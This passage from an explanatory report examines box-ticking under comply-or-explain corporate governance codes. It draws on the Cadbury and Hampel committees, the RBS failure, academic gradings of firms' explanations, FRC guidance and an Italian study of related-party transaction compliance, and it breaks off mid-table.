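# Box-ticking under comply-or-explain disclosure codes, and whether frontier AI safety disclosure would repeat it

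## What is "comply or explain", and what counts as box-ticking?

Under "comply or explain", a company must either follow the provisions of a published code or state publicly why it departs from them. The approach began in Britain in 1992 as a rule on corporate governance, meaning how companies listed on the London Stock Exchange run and supervise their boards. By 2012 every member state of the European Union and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the British code, according to Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance, in *Comply or Explain* (2012), an essay collection from the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code. The United States was the notable exception.

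The usual complaint about "comply or explain" is box-ticking, meaning that companies satisfy the code in form but not in substance. People use the word for at least four different behaviours, and it matters which one they mean. Some are visible to anyone who reads a company's annual report, but others are almost impossible to see from outside the company.

### How the regime works

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, a businessman. Investors had lost confidence in company accounts, particularly after the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck collapsed without any warning in their published figures, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), soon known as the Cadbury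 Committee, produced a Code of Best Practice with nineteen items in about three pages. Some items are narrow. For example, a director's service contract should not run beyond three years without shareholders' approval, and the board should have an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors (directors who sit on the board but do not manage the business). Others are broad, such as the item saying that non-executives should bring independent judgement to questions of strategy.

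A code of this kind has no force until somebody attaches a duty to it. The stock exchange did so through its listing rules, the conditions that a company accepts in return for having its shares traded. For financial years ending after 30 June 1993, a listed company had to state in its annual report whether it complied with the code, and to identify and give reasons for any departure. The exchange could enforce this like any other listing obligation, up to a formal public censure. The rule required only the statement, so a company could in principle depart from all nineteen items and still satisfy the rule, provided that it disclosed each departure and gave a reason.

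The board then chooses, item by item, whether to comply or explain, and reporting a departure takes more work than reporting compliance. The Cadbury Committee required boards to address each departure individually but did not expect them to comment separately on the items they followed. Twenty years later, Becht observed in the Financial Reporting Council's collection that a fully compliant company needs only a single sentence, while a major company with unusual arrangements may need over a hundred pages. He added that having to explain is embarrassing. Dutch and South African code-writers tried to remove the embarrassment by changing "comply" to "apply", but Becht thought it debatable whether the change achieved anything.

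Under the 1992 scheme, auditors reviewed a company's compliance statement before publication, but only for the eleven of nineteen provisions where they could verify compliance objectively. These included the audit committee and the length of directors' contracts. The other eight included the calibre and independence of the non-executives and the balance of power at the top of the company, which are arguably the items an investor would most want checked.

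Finally, investors read the statement and decide whether a reason is good enough. If they think it isn't, they can press the board, vote against directors or sell their shares. In the original design, no official body ruled on the quality of an explanation. The Cadbury Committee relied primarily on what it called "market-based regulation".

The committee preferred this arrangement to a law partly because it wanted flexibility, since companies differ and a board may have a sound reason to organise itself in its own way. It also expected that a law would set a minimum standard, and that boards would be more likely to comply with its letter than with its spirit. The committee, which invented comply or explain, therefore presented it partly as a cure for box-ticking. But it also told companies that legislation would probably follow if they did not support the voluntary code, which gave boards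 a motive to be seen complying whatever they thought of the provisions.

### The Hampel Committee's complaint

After about five years, "comply or explain" was drawing the same complaint as the approach it was meant to improve on. A second committee, under the industrialist Sir Ronald Hampel, reviewed how companies and investors had used the Cadbury code and a later code on directors' pay. The Committee on Corporate Governance's *Final Report* (1998) describes "box ticking" by name and attributes it first to investors. According to the report, companies believed that shareholders and their advisers checked only whether a company had followed the letter of each rule, and ticked a box if it had. The committee objected that no single answer to questions such as how many non-executives a board needs is right for every company, and said investors should judge a considered explanation on its merits.

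The Hampel Committee then warned that if only ticks counted, lazy or unscrupulous directors could arrange to have the boxes ticked while ignoring the substance of the rules. It added that the next disaster might even happen at a company with, "on paper, a 100% record of compliance".

This was testimony, and of the 252 organisations and individuals who wrote to the committee, 114 were public companies and only 14 were institutional investors. Companies had an interest in complaining that shareholders were too rigid. The warning about directors rests on an argument about incentives, not a count of cases, but it would be a reasonable worry even if cases were few.

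The Hampel Committee's remedy was to separate principles from provisions. A principle is a broad aim, such as preventing any individual or small group from dominating the board's decisions. A provision is a specific, checkable recommendation under a principle, such as having different people as chair and chief executive. The committee said companies should be asked how far they comply with detailed guidelines, but how they apply principles in practice. The stock exchange accordingly split the annual statement into two parts, requiring a company first to describe how it applied the principles, and then to state whether it complied with the provisions and explain any departure.

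In *Thinking Outside the Box*, the Cambridge legal scholar Reddy explains that the drafters hoped a board that departed from a provision could defend itself by showing that it still served the principle, and a board that followed the provision would have to think about its purpose. But later versions of the code added more layers, until the narrative half of the statement had to describe how the company applied more than sixty separate elements. Respondents to a 2007 consultation complained that the result was boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in any company's report.

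### Four behaviours under one word

By 2017, 66% of the companies in the FTSE 350 (the 350 largest on the London market) declared that they followed every provision of the British code, up from 50% in 2011, and 95% declared that they followed all but one or two. Reddy, who reports these figures, notes that the Financial Reporting Council itself warned that they might be a sign of box-ticking. The figures measure formal compliance, which is what companies declare, and not actual compliance, which is what an outsider would find on checking. Even a company that passes such a check may not be serving the provision's purpose.

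The rule about chairs and chief executives shows how a provision differs from the principle behind it. The chief executive runs the business under the supervision of the board, which the chair runs, so someone who holds both posts leads the body that is supposed to supervise them. The Cadbury Committee wanted a clearly accepted division of responsibilities, so that no individual had "unfettered powers of decision", but it tolerated a combined post if the board had a strong independent element with a recognised senior member. The Hampel Committee preferred to see the two jobs separate "in reality as well as in name", and expected any board that combined them to justify doing so. Later versions of the code made separation a provision, under the principle that no individual should have unfettered power.

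In **hollow compliance**, a company follows the letter of the provision but misses its aim. For example, different people serve as chair and chief executive, but the chair defers to the chief executive on everything that matters, and the rest of the board follows the chair. Reddy uses this case to illustrate what he means by box-ticking. The company's statement is true, but a reader of the annual report cannot tell this board from one with a forceful chair, because the deference happens in meetings and the company does not publish what people said there.

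**Ill-fitting compliance.** A company can also follow a provision that does not suit it, because following is easier than explaining. Suppose one person has been both chair and chief executive for years and has done both jobs well, overseen by strong independent directors. The board splits the posts anyway to avoid an argument with shareholders. Such arguments do occur. When the retailer Marks & Spencer combined the posts in 2008, the head of one large investor remarked that the company should be complying and not explaining.

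Reddy counts this as the other main form of box-ticking, since it throws away the flexibility that justified the regime. He points out that research has not conclusively shown that splitting the posts improves company performance in developed countries, so for some firms the split may have only drawbacks. The same research does not show that splitting does harm, however, and not everyone would call the behaviour a failure. In her foreword to the Financial Reporting Council's essays, its chairman, Baroness Hogg, cited the decline of the combined post, common in 1992 and "highly unusual" by 2012, as evidence that the code had worked. Presumably some boards made the change because they saw its merit and others merely gave in, but their annual reports would look the same.

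**Untrue claims.** Formal and actual compliance differ when a company claims to follow a provision but doesn't. Readers can easily detect this if the company has to publish the underlying fact anyway. For example, if one person is both chair and chief executive, any reader can refute a claim of full compliance by looking at the list of directors. Otherwise, detecting an untrue claim takes information from inside the firm. A board might declare that it has a clearly accepted division of responsibilities between chair and chief executive when the directors never agreed on one. The annual report need not reveal this, and the balance of power at the top was among the items that the 1992 scheme left out of the auditors' review.

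**Empty explanations.** A company can also depart from the provision and give an uninformative reason, or none. For example, it combines the posts of chair and chief executive and writes that the board considers this to be in the best interests of shareholders, which any company could say about any departure. A useful explanation would describe the circumstances (the chief executive left suddenly, and the chair is covering until a successor arrives next spring) and name an independent director whom the other directors can approach with concerns in the meantime.

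A reader can judge this from the text alone. Readers can also tell when a company gives no reason at all, provided its departure from the code is public. They cannot judge whether a specific and plausible reason is the real one.

This unevenness affects how researchers can measure box-ticking. They can grade the explanations in thousands of annual reports. To count untrue claims, they must compare each company's declaration with something else, such as its description of its own board elsewhere in the same report. Hollow and ill-fitting compliance leave so little trace in documents that evidence about them tends to come from interviews, or from inquiries after something has gone badly wrong.

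### Royal Bank of Scotland

One such inquiry concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which failed in October 2008 and needed £45.5 billion of government capital to survive. In 2003 its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had identified the chief executive's dominance as a risk. Reddy points out that RBS kept confirming in successive annual reports, including the one for 2007, that it complied with the provision separating chair and chief executive, but did not discuss how it had dealt with the risk.

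RBS's compliance with this provision was hollow, because the other categories do not fit. Its claim to comply was true, since different people served as chair and chief executive. It declared no departure, so there was no explanation to grade. There is also no sign that the provision suited the bank poorly, because a separate chair is especially useful when the chief executive is dominant. Nor was RBS ticking every box without looking, since for 2007 it declared a departure from a different provision, on who takes the final decision about executive directors' pay, and gave a reason.

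The Financial Services Authority's inquiry, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), found much the same gap between form and substance across the board's work. The directors had relevant experience, the agendas covered the right subjects and the committees followed their procedures. The investigators found no formal failure of governance, but they concluded that there had been "substantive failures of Board effectiveness".

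The investigators' main example was the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007. The board and its chairman's committee met often to discuss it, and the directors knew they had been able to learn little about what they were buying. The information ABN AMRO supplied in April 2007 amounted to two lever arch folders and a CD. Interviews indicated that no director ever proposed not going ahead with the purchase. The investigators wrote that process alone may be little more than a "box-ticking affirmation" that the proper structures exist.

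The case has limits, and Reddy offers it only as an example "of sorts". The regulator recorded its concern in 2003, but the chairman at the time of the ABN AMRO purchase took office in 2006. The Financial Services Authority credited him with making room for directors to challenge the executives, which suggests he was not a subservient chair. It also traced the bank's failure to many causes, including thin capital, heavy dependence on short-term borrowing and a crisis that hit other banks too. RBS is therefore good evidence that a company can truthfully report compliance while the danger the provision exists to prevent is still present, but much weaker evidence that box-ticking caused the bank to fail.

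The RBS case also suggests how hard hollow compliance is to detect. The regulator's supervisors had more access to the bank than any shareholder could have, and the 2003 concern was in their own files. Yet they formed a positive view of the bank's high-level governance when they assessed it in 2006 and again in 2007.

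## How good are the reasons firms give for departing from a code?

British evidence suggests that the reasons firms give are mostly poor. In the annual reports that researchers have graded, from 1998 to 2012, companies gave no adequate reason for between a sixth and a third of the departures they declared. Many of their other reasons could have come from any company. Estimates of the share of explanations that were good range from about a fifth to nearly three fifths, largely because the researchers used different standards. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) applies a stricter standard still. In a sample of annual reports that it reviewed in 2020, it found 74 departures and only four explanations it considered high quality.

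### None, general and specific

The largest British count comes from three finance researchers at the London School of Economics. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 companies in the FTSE 350 from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. They left out financial companies, whose other regulations might affect how they govern themselves. They checked eight provisions:

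- different people should be chair and chief executive;
- the board should have a senior independent director, meaning a non-executive other than the chair to whom people can take concerns;
- non-executives should make up at least a third of the board;
- most of the non-executives should be independent of management;
- executives' notice periods should be a year or less;
- the nomination, remuneration and audit committees should each exist and have suitable members (three provisions).

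They had 1,286 annual reports, and so 10,288 observations. Companies complied in 8,712 of these (84.7%), which leaves 1,576 departures.

The researchers first checked whether companies had given any reason at all, and found none for 17% of departures. This share barely moved until a slight fall at the very end of the period. These companies were breaking the letter of the regime as well as its spirit. They were most often silent about departures on the proportion of non-executives, their independence and the remuneration committee, leaving more than a quarter unexplained. For audit and nomination committees, they left under a tenth unexplained.

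They then divided the remaining reasons into specific ones, which contained something verifiable about the company's own circumstances, and general ones, which did not. For example, BBA and Reuters both had no senior independent director. BBA gave a specific reason in 1998, writing that three non-executives had joined in the past twelve months and that the board should be "given time to settle into its new composition" before choosing one. Reuters gave a general reason in 1999, writing that it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present".

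On most provisions, roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. Companies did best on the senior independent director, where more than 40% of departures had a specific reason, and worst on the nomination committee, at 14%. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues thought variety was part of what made explanations good. Companies without a senior independent director gave a variety of reasons, such as the risk of dividing the board or the strength of the non-executives already on it. Companies that departed from the provision on remuneration committees often just asserted that complying would not be in their interest.

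This is a fairly generous test. The researchers did not judge whether a reason made business sense, and they called their own count of good explanations "optimistic". One of their examples of a good explanation comes from GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2002 had to give its executive directors 24 months' notice. The company argued at length that one-year contracts would weaken the protection of its intellectual property and make its pay less competitive globally. The explanation is specific, but the directors' contracts already contained non-competition and confidentiality clauses, so a sceptical shareholder might wonder how much protection the second year of notice added.

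A company can also write at length about departing from a code without giving a reason. In 2004 the supermarket group Morrison had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee. In its annual report, the company described what it did instead in each case; for example, the chairman and the managing director appraised the directors' pay. It never explained why this suited it better than following the code, and the researchers classed the explanation as general.

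From 2001 onwards, the share of specific reasons rose and the share of general ones fell, but individual companies hardly improved. Most kept the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. Those with poor explanations switched sooner, which raised the average among the companies that remained. Companies that had complied and then stopped gave even worse explanations. Most gave no reason, and only one in the sample gave a specific reason about something more lasting than an event such as a chief executive's sudden resignation.

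The last finding matters because the main argument for "comply or explain" is that companies differ in lasting ways. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out that a compulsory rule with a grace period would handle temporary departures just as well. They suggest comparing the number of specific reasons with the number of unexplained departures for each provision, as a rough measure of the benefits and drawbacks of flexibility. For the three provisions with the most unexplained departures, those departures outnumbered specific reasons. Some companies that published no explanation may have had good reasons and given them privately to their large shareholders, but the researchers answer that such a company could have published the same reasons at almost no extra cost.

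### How companies justify a departure

Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'*, looked more closely at the kinds of argument companies use. They found 708 departures in the 2006 compliance statements and reports of 257 large companies in Britain and Germany. Two of them separately sorted fifty passages into categories of their own, compared their categories, repeated this with another hundred passages and then coded the rest. German law requires companies to disclose departures but not to give reasons (the German code itself asks for those), so the British results are the better guide to how companies explain themselves when they have to.

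The British part of the sample had 129 companies, of which 67 declared full compliance. The others declared 138 departures between them. Adding up the researchers' categories gives the following picture:

| What the company offered | Share of 138 British departures |
|---|---|
| The departure alone, with no reason | 14% |
| A description of what it did instead, with no reason | 17% |
| An empty justification | 9% |
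| A temporary or transitional reason, such as a director's departure or a recent stock market listing | 39% |
| A lasting reason to do with the company or its industry | 12% |
| An objection to the provision itself | 7% |
| Other, such as international practice | 2% |

Firms gave no real reason for about two in five departures. Among the rest, temporary circumstances were more than three times as common as lasting ones, which fits what Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found in earlier reports. Firms cited the kind of lasting difference the regime was meant to accommodate for only about one departure in eight.

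Some companies object to the provision itself, arguing that the recommendation is wrong in general, whatever their own circumstances. These objections don't fit the usual grading. They contain no verifiable facts about the firm, so a grader looking for those would presumably class them as general. Yet they may be the most candid explanation a board could give. It was mainly the very largest companies that made them. The top thirty did so for five of their 18 departures, and the smallest fifty in the sample for two of their 73.

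In *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), the published version of the work, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts treat all of these as "legitimacy tactics", or ways of presenting a departure so that readers will accept it. This view of explanations is useful because it does not assume that the board acted for the reason it stated.

### Easier to find, no more specific

Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, tried to measure quality more broadly. They studied FTSE 350 companies, excluding investment trusts and a few others, in 2004/5 and 2011/12, each the first year under a revised code. The share of companies declaring at least one departure fell from 75% to 47%, and those companies published 646 explanations, 438 in the first period and 208 in the second.

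Shrives and Brennan scored seven characteristics, drawing partly on the qualities that accounting standards expect of financial information. These were location, comprehensiveness, originality, length, complexity, specificity and attestation (whether an auditor had raised any concern). They tested originality on a small subset only. The main results for the other six were:

| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
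|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies putting explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies giving the provision's number together with a description of the departure | 36% | 58% |
| Length | Average number of words | 74 | 87 |
| Complexity | Average Flesch readability score (60 or more is standard English) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Complexity | Average share of passive sentences | 29% | 27% |
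| Specificity | Explanations with details particular to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors raising a concern | None | None |

Companies' explanations became longer, easier to find and more likely to name the provision being departed from, but overall they were no more likely to give a specific reason. The share of general explanations rose from 25% to 33%, while the share that were missing or inadequate fell only from 30% to 27%. Specific reasons became more common among the hundred largest companies and less common among the next 250.

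A common failing was not mentioning a departure that the company had corrected by the end of the year. The code applies to the whole year, so shareholders should still learn why the company departed from it.

Of these measures, the passive voice is a more telling sign than length or readability. A board that writes "the Code has not been complied with" avoids saying who decided not to comply, or how. Shrives and Brennan treated 100 to 199 words as the ideal length, but admitted that their bands were somewhat arbitrary. The Flesch formula penalises long words and sentences, and it is hard to explain a departure involving an independent non-executive director on the remuneration committee without long words.

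The auditors' silence is little evidence of the explanations' quality, good or bad. They had to review only nine provisions, and had to check only that the company had disclosed any departure, not that its explanation was good. Their reports used nearly identical wording taken from official guidance. In 2004/5 the auditors of six companies evidently reused old text, since they referred to the seven provisions they had to review under the previous code instead of the nine under the code then in force.

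Shrives and Brennan's figure of 45% for specific reasons in 2004/5 is about double what Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found on most provisions for the years just before. The studies' methods differ too much for this to show a sudden improvement. Shrives and Brennan covered the whole code instead of eight provisions, included banks and insurers, and accepted details such as a director's name or years of service as signs of a specific reason. The two teams would probably have classified many of the same explanations differently.

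### Copied wording and boilerplate

If companies write explanations only to satisfy the rule, they might copy from each other. Shrives and Brennan tested this with Turnitin, the plagiarism-detection software. They uploaded the 32 explanations that dealt only with the separation of chair and chief executive, a provision they chose because it is prominent and widely seen as important.

The software found many matches, but little copying between companies. More than two thirds of the explanations matched the company's own annual report completely, as one would expect. More than a third matched student essays, apparently because students had quoted them in coursework. Twelve overlapped with other companies' explanations, but only because the companies had used the code's wording to describe what they were departing from. They wrote the reasons in their own words.

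Shrives and Brennan said it was difficult to draw conclusions from such limited results. Boards are also likely to think about a departure like combining the two top jobs, so copying may be more common on provisions they think about less. The software finds shared strings of words, so it would miss two companies that gave the same empty reason in different words. Shrives and Brennan did find some signs that companies reused their own explanations from one year to the next. That may be harmless if nothing has changed, though the FRC has since told companies with an indefinite departure to explain it afresh each year.

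The evidence of copying is stronger in Greece. *Does the "capstone" of the "comply or explain" system work in practice?* (Thanasas, Kontogeorga and Drogalas, 2018) covers the 2017 statements of 162 companies, about 80% of those on the Athens Stock Exchange, and reports 1,211 departures. The researchers concluded that companies tended to imitate each other and that some, mainly small ones, copied others' phrases verbatim. In their view, managers were trying to give a logical-sounding justification rather than describe how their companies really worked. They inferred this motive from the text alone, but the verbatim copying makes it plausible. Greek companies also had far more explanations to write, averaging more than seven departures each, compared with two or three for British companies that departed at all.

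Dutch companies seem to have favoured generic reasons as well. Shrives and Brennan cite Akkermans and colleagues, who found that many companies offered only "generally applicable arguments" under the Dutch code in 2004. They also summarise work by Hooghiemstra, who scored Dutch companies' explanations from 2005 to 2009, giving one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for a specific one. He found less informative explanations at companies with weaker boards and fewer analysts following them.

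Boilerplate is a wider problem than copying, because a company can write it without looking at anyone else's report. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives the example "People are central to our success" and criticises companies that repeat the code's language without adding anything about themselves. Boilerplate also appears where there is no departure to explain. When the FRC (2026) issued new guidance in March, it said a culture of suspicion towards departures led companies to declare full compliance and publish boilerplate even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better.

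### The regulator's five tests

The FRC has set out what it wants from an explanation in two editions of the same guidance. In the first, the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), it reported the result of four good explanations for 74 departures, from a random sample of 100 companies. It called most of the others inadequate, although only one departure had no explanation at all. The current edition, the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), keeps the same five tests. A good explanation should:

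1. set the context, by naming the provision and describing the circumstances;
2. give a convincing rationale for the alternative the company has chosen;
3. consider the risks of the alternative and describe what the company is doing about them;
4. say whether the company intends to comply, and when;
5. be understandable and persuasive.

This standard is much stricter than the academic one. BBA's explanation about its new directors would count as specific by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' standard, but the passage they quote mentions no risks and sets no date, so it would probably not meet the third and fourth criteria. But the FRC has relaxed its position a little. In 2021 it expected companies to address all five criteria, while in 2026 it calls them a "helpful checklist" and leaves companies to decide how far they need to address each one.

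In its guidance, the FRC pays particular attention to Provision 9, which says the chair should be independent when appointed and should not also be the chief executive. Companies depart from it more often than from most provisions, and the FRC says their explanations are often vague. It quotes one company as saying that its chair's lack of independence "was fully explained and justified at the time of appointment". Another wrote that its non-executives "have determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively". The first leaves readers to find the explanation in an earlier document, and the second gives a conclusion without the reasoning. Neither statement covers the risks of having a chair who is not independent, or whether a new chair could do the job as well.

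These examples already appeared in the 2021 edition, and one refers to compliance at 31 December 2019. At that time, 16 companies in the FRC's sample had declared a departure from Provision 9, and the FRC found none of their explanations satisfactory. The quotations show what the FRC means by "vague", but they are not evidence of how companies were writing in 2026.

The FRC's annual reviews have reached varying verdicts on the quality of firms' explanations. According to FM magazine's *UK FRC*, the 2023 review found unexplained departures and boilerplate that failed to show why the departure benefited the company. The FRC (2024) said that quality could still improve. A year later, the FRC (2025) announced that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations, though the review itself described some as narrow and unclear. The latest verdict, in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate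 Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), is that quality is "inconsistent and continues to require improvement".

The number of companies declaring at least one departure has also varied. Out of 100 sampled each year, it was 73 in the 2022 review, then 63, 28, 25 and, in 2026, 39. Part of the earlier fall probably came from a single provision, on aligning executives' pensions with those of other staff, which used to produce many departures but produced only three by 2025. The 2026 review is the first under a revised code and uses a fresh random sample, so the rise may not mean that boards have become more willing to depart from the code. Companies do at least seem to have become better at naming the provisions they depart from. According to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, nearly all departing companies now do so, whereas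 Shrives and Brennan found that almost four in ten did not in 2011/12.

It is much harder to tell whether the reasons themselves are better. The FRC gave examples in its 2025 discussion of explanations, but no count to compare with the four out of 74.

### Is the reason true?

Everyone who grades explanations, including the FRC, mainly grades the text, so a specific reason scores well whether or not it is the real one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues mention in a footnote that two of them checked whether explanations were true wherever they could and found some inaccurate ones, but they do not say how many. Graders also see only the departures a company admits to, and some companies claim full compliance when they have departed from the code.

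A reader could have confirmed from BBA's annual report that three directors were new. No published document would show whether the board was really waiting for them to settle in, or simply did not want a senior independent director and was using their arrival as an excuse. The detail is still useful because shareholders can check it and ask about it, whereas nobody can check a statement that an appointment is "unnecessary at present". But a company that knows graders look for names, dates and mitigating actions can supply them without changing anything else.

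The fourth of the FRC's tests helps a little here, because if a company says when it will comply, readers can check the following year whether it did. But a temporary reason can last a long time. In its 2025 review, the FRC discussed a provision that asks boards to have an outsider assess their performance at least every three years. Its example of a stronger explanation came from a board whose external review had been due in 2021. Each year, the board's nomination committee had decided that recent changes in the board's membership would limit the value of an external review. The company carried out what it called a rigorous internal review instead. It gave reasons, dates and an alternative, and promised to decide on the best method during 2025, about four years after the external review was due.

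## How often is a claim of compliance untrue in substance?

Nobody has measured a general rate, but the partial figures are high. In Italy, about 86% of listed companies formally complied with the governance code on deals with insiders in 2007, but researchers judged that only 33% had satisfactory procedures. In Britain, most companies that departed from a new provision on executive pensions in 2020 did not declare it. The Italian gap partly reflects a strict marking scheme, so it is not a count of false statements. The British figures come closer to such a count but cover only one provision.

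### Deals with insiders

The Italian figures come from Bianchi, Ciavarella, Novembre and colleagues (2010), in *Comply or explain? Investor protection through Corporate Governance Codes*. All four worked at Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, but wrote in a personal capacity. Assonime, an association of Italian companies, had reported that more than 95% of listed companies declared compliance with the national code, yet most academic researchers were sceptical about the quality of Italian corporate governance. Because the code was roughly in line with international standards, the four suspected that the declarations did not match what companies did.

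They tested this on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and someone with influence over it, such as a director or controlling shareholder. For example, a family that controls a listed company might sell it a warehouse for twice its value. The family receives the whole overpayment but bears only part of the cost as a shareholder, while the other shareholders bear the rest. Economists call this tunnelling. It is a serious risk in Italy, where families controlled 174 of the 236 companies in the final sample.

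The subject also suited the method because companies had to describe how they handled these deals, not just state that they followed the code, which gave the researchers descriptions to assess. The code was the main source of rules on these deals, because Consob had drafted a regulation but not yet adopted it. No independent body checked what companies declared.

### How the researchers scored companies

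The Italian code has principles, criteria and comments. Companies must follow the principles and criteria or explain why not. Under the criteria, a board should adopt a procedure for related-party transactions and approve the significant ones itself. It should also decide which transactions need an opinion from the internal audit committee or help from independent experts, and have a way of handling directors' conflicts of interest. The comments make more specific suggestions that companies should consider but need not follow.

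Bianchi and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 5, with up to two points for how it identified significant deals and up to three for how it approved them.

| What the company's rules provide | Points |
|---|---|
| **Identifying significant deals** | |
| Numerical threshold, with ordinary business included | 2 |
| Numerical threshold, with ordinary business exempt | 1 |
| No numerical threshold, but ordinary business included | 0.5 |
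| Neither | 0 |
| **Approving them** | |
| Prior opinion from the internal audit committee | 1 if binding, 0.5 if not |
| Independent advisers | 1 if independent directors choose them, 0.5 if the board does |
| Directors with an interest abstain or leave | 1 if binding, 0.75 for a unanimous board vote instead, 0.5 if not binding |

The threshold has a lot of weight in the score because a board without one can decide that any awkward deal is insignificant. The researchers treated a company as actually compliant if it scored more than 2. Suppose a company reviews deals above a fixed sum but exempts ordinary business (1 point), asks the audit committee for a non-binding opinion (0.5), lets the board choose advisers (0.5) and invites directors with a conflict to leave the room (0.5). It passes with 2.5 points, but would fail with 1.5 if it had no fixed sum.

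The study began with all 262 companies on Italy's main market at the end of 2007. The researchers dropped 26, most of which had since left the market, because they could find neither a governance report nor a written procedure. The other 236 scored 1.76 on average, and 77 of them (32.6%) passed. By contrast, Assonime had counted 250 of 291 companies (85.9%) that had adopted a procedure in line with the code and described it.

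The difference in the companies covered cannot explain the gap between these percentages. Only 41 of Assonime's 291 companies failed its test. If the 236 companies were all among those 291, then at least 118 of them, or half, complied formally but did not pass the researchers' test, even if all 41 failures were in the smaller group.

### Which companies fell short

Bianchi and colleagues broke down the results by sector and by stock market index:

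| Group | Formally compliant | Actually compliant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial companies | 88.6% | 46.7% | 42 |
| Non-financial companies | 85.5% | 30.6% | 55 |
| S&P Mib (largest companies) | 94.6% | 44.4% | 50 |
| Midex (next largest) | 95.3% | 44.7% | 51 |
| All Star (smaller companies) | 94.9% | 31.9% | 63 |
| Companies outside these indices | 75.0% | 23.7% | 51 |

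They concluded that the gap was wider for smaller companies. This is clearly true of the All Star group. The companies outside the three indices had the worst procedures, but fewer of them claimed to comply, so their gap was about the same as that of the largest companies. The pattern is simpler in the ratio of actual to formal compliance, which was nearly a half for the two groups of larger companies and about a third for the other two.

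The researchers then ran regressions, which estimate how the score varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Size had no statistically significant effect in any of them. Every regression also included a characteristic of the board, so small companies may have scored badly because of the kind of boards they had. The regressions could also easily have missed a difference between small and medium-sized companies, because they measured size by each company's share of the sample's total market value, which a few giants dominate. The advantage of financial companies disappeared in several versions.

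The composition of the audit committee mattered more. Companies where independent directors formed a majority of the committee scored between 0.56 and 0.76 points higher, depending on the other variables in the regression. The number of independent directors on the whole board made no clear difference. Bianchi and colleagues took this to mean that independent directors have more effect when they have a specific job. But part of the result may come from the scoring, because a company earns up to a point for consulting the audit committee, and a board is presumably more willing to consult an independent one. Companies with directors appointed by minority shareholders also tended to score higher, though less consistently, and only 26 companies had such directors.

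Active investors seemed to matter as well. Companies scored about 0.6 points higher if institutional investors, such as fund managers, had attended the 2008 general meeting. A large institutional shareholding on its own had no clear effect. Because investors might prefer companies that are already well run, the researchers repeated the analysis using attendance in 2005, before the code was revised in 2006. The effect was weaker but still significant for foreign investors. This makes it less likely that good procedures in 2007 attracted the investors, though foreign investors may have favoured better-run companies all along.

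Companies in pyramids tended to score worse. In a pyramid, a family might own just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third. The family controls the third company but has provided only about an eighth of its capital, so it bears only about 13 cents of each euro that company loses on a bad deal. The score fell by roughly a quarter of a point for each additional vote the controlling shareholder had per unit of capital invested. This fits the theory that owners with more to gain from tunnelling adopt weaker safeguards, but the statistical evidence was only moderately strong.

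Companies with non-voting shares or voting caps scored somewhat higher. The researchers had not expected this, because these devices also give some shareholders more control than their investment would. They suggested that such companies feel a need to reassure minority shareholders. Family control itself had no clear effect. Together, the characteristics explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

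### What a low score means

Bianchi and colleagues scored companies on what they wrote about their procedures. A company with strict safeguards and a careless report would score badly, so some of the gap may reflect poor description rather than poor practice. However, companies that adopted the code had to disclose how they put its recommendations into practice, so leaving out safeguards was also a failure to comply. Scores could also be too high. A company that wrote that directors with a conflict must leave the room, but then let them stay, would still get the full point. Detecting such cases requires evidence about conduct, such as the later rule-breaking that researchers examined in Thailand.

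The marking scheme is a bigger problem because it gives points for safeguards that appear only in the comments, which companies did not have to follow. A board could approve all significant deals itself, define "significant" in words instead of numbers, and get a non-binding opinion from the audit committee. Those arrangements might well satisfy the criteria, but they would earn only half a point or a point. The company would then fail the researchers' test even though its claim to comply was true.

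The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. A company with full marks for identifying deals and none for approving them scores 2 and fails, while a company with the opposite combination scores 3 and passes. The published distribution of scores for 234 companies shows the effect of other pass marks. If companies needed more than 1.5 points, 47% would pass, and if they needed more than 1, 64% would. Even 64% is more than 20 percentage points below Assonime's figure. Fifty-one companies scored half a point or less, meaning they described at most one weak safeguard.

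The gap remains under a much more lenient standard, but its size depends heavily on the standard used, so it would be wrong to say that two thirds of Italian companies made false claims. Bianchi and colleagues argue that if a code collects best practices, it is natural that only some companies follow all of them, but strange that nearly all declare that they do. They add that if the code sets minimum standards, somebody needs to check the declarations.

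### Undeclared departures in Britain

HSF Kramer's *FRC annual review of the UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020), a law firm's summary, reports the regulator's concern that an unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their reports. Compliance with some provisions can be judged without a marking scheme. The British code, for example, limits a chair's time on the board to nine years. In its guidance the following year, the FRC described a company that did not acknowledge a departure from the code although its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years.

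The best figures concern Provision 38, the one on aligning executives' pensions with those of other staff. In the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), 43% of the companies that had not yet done this declared a departure, up from 16% a year earlier. The FRC also gives the number of companies that declared one, which was 27 in 2021 and 11 in 2020, each out of a sample of 100. From these figures, one can work out roughly how many companies kept quiet:

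| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
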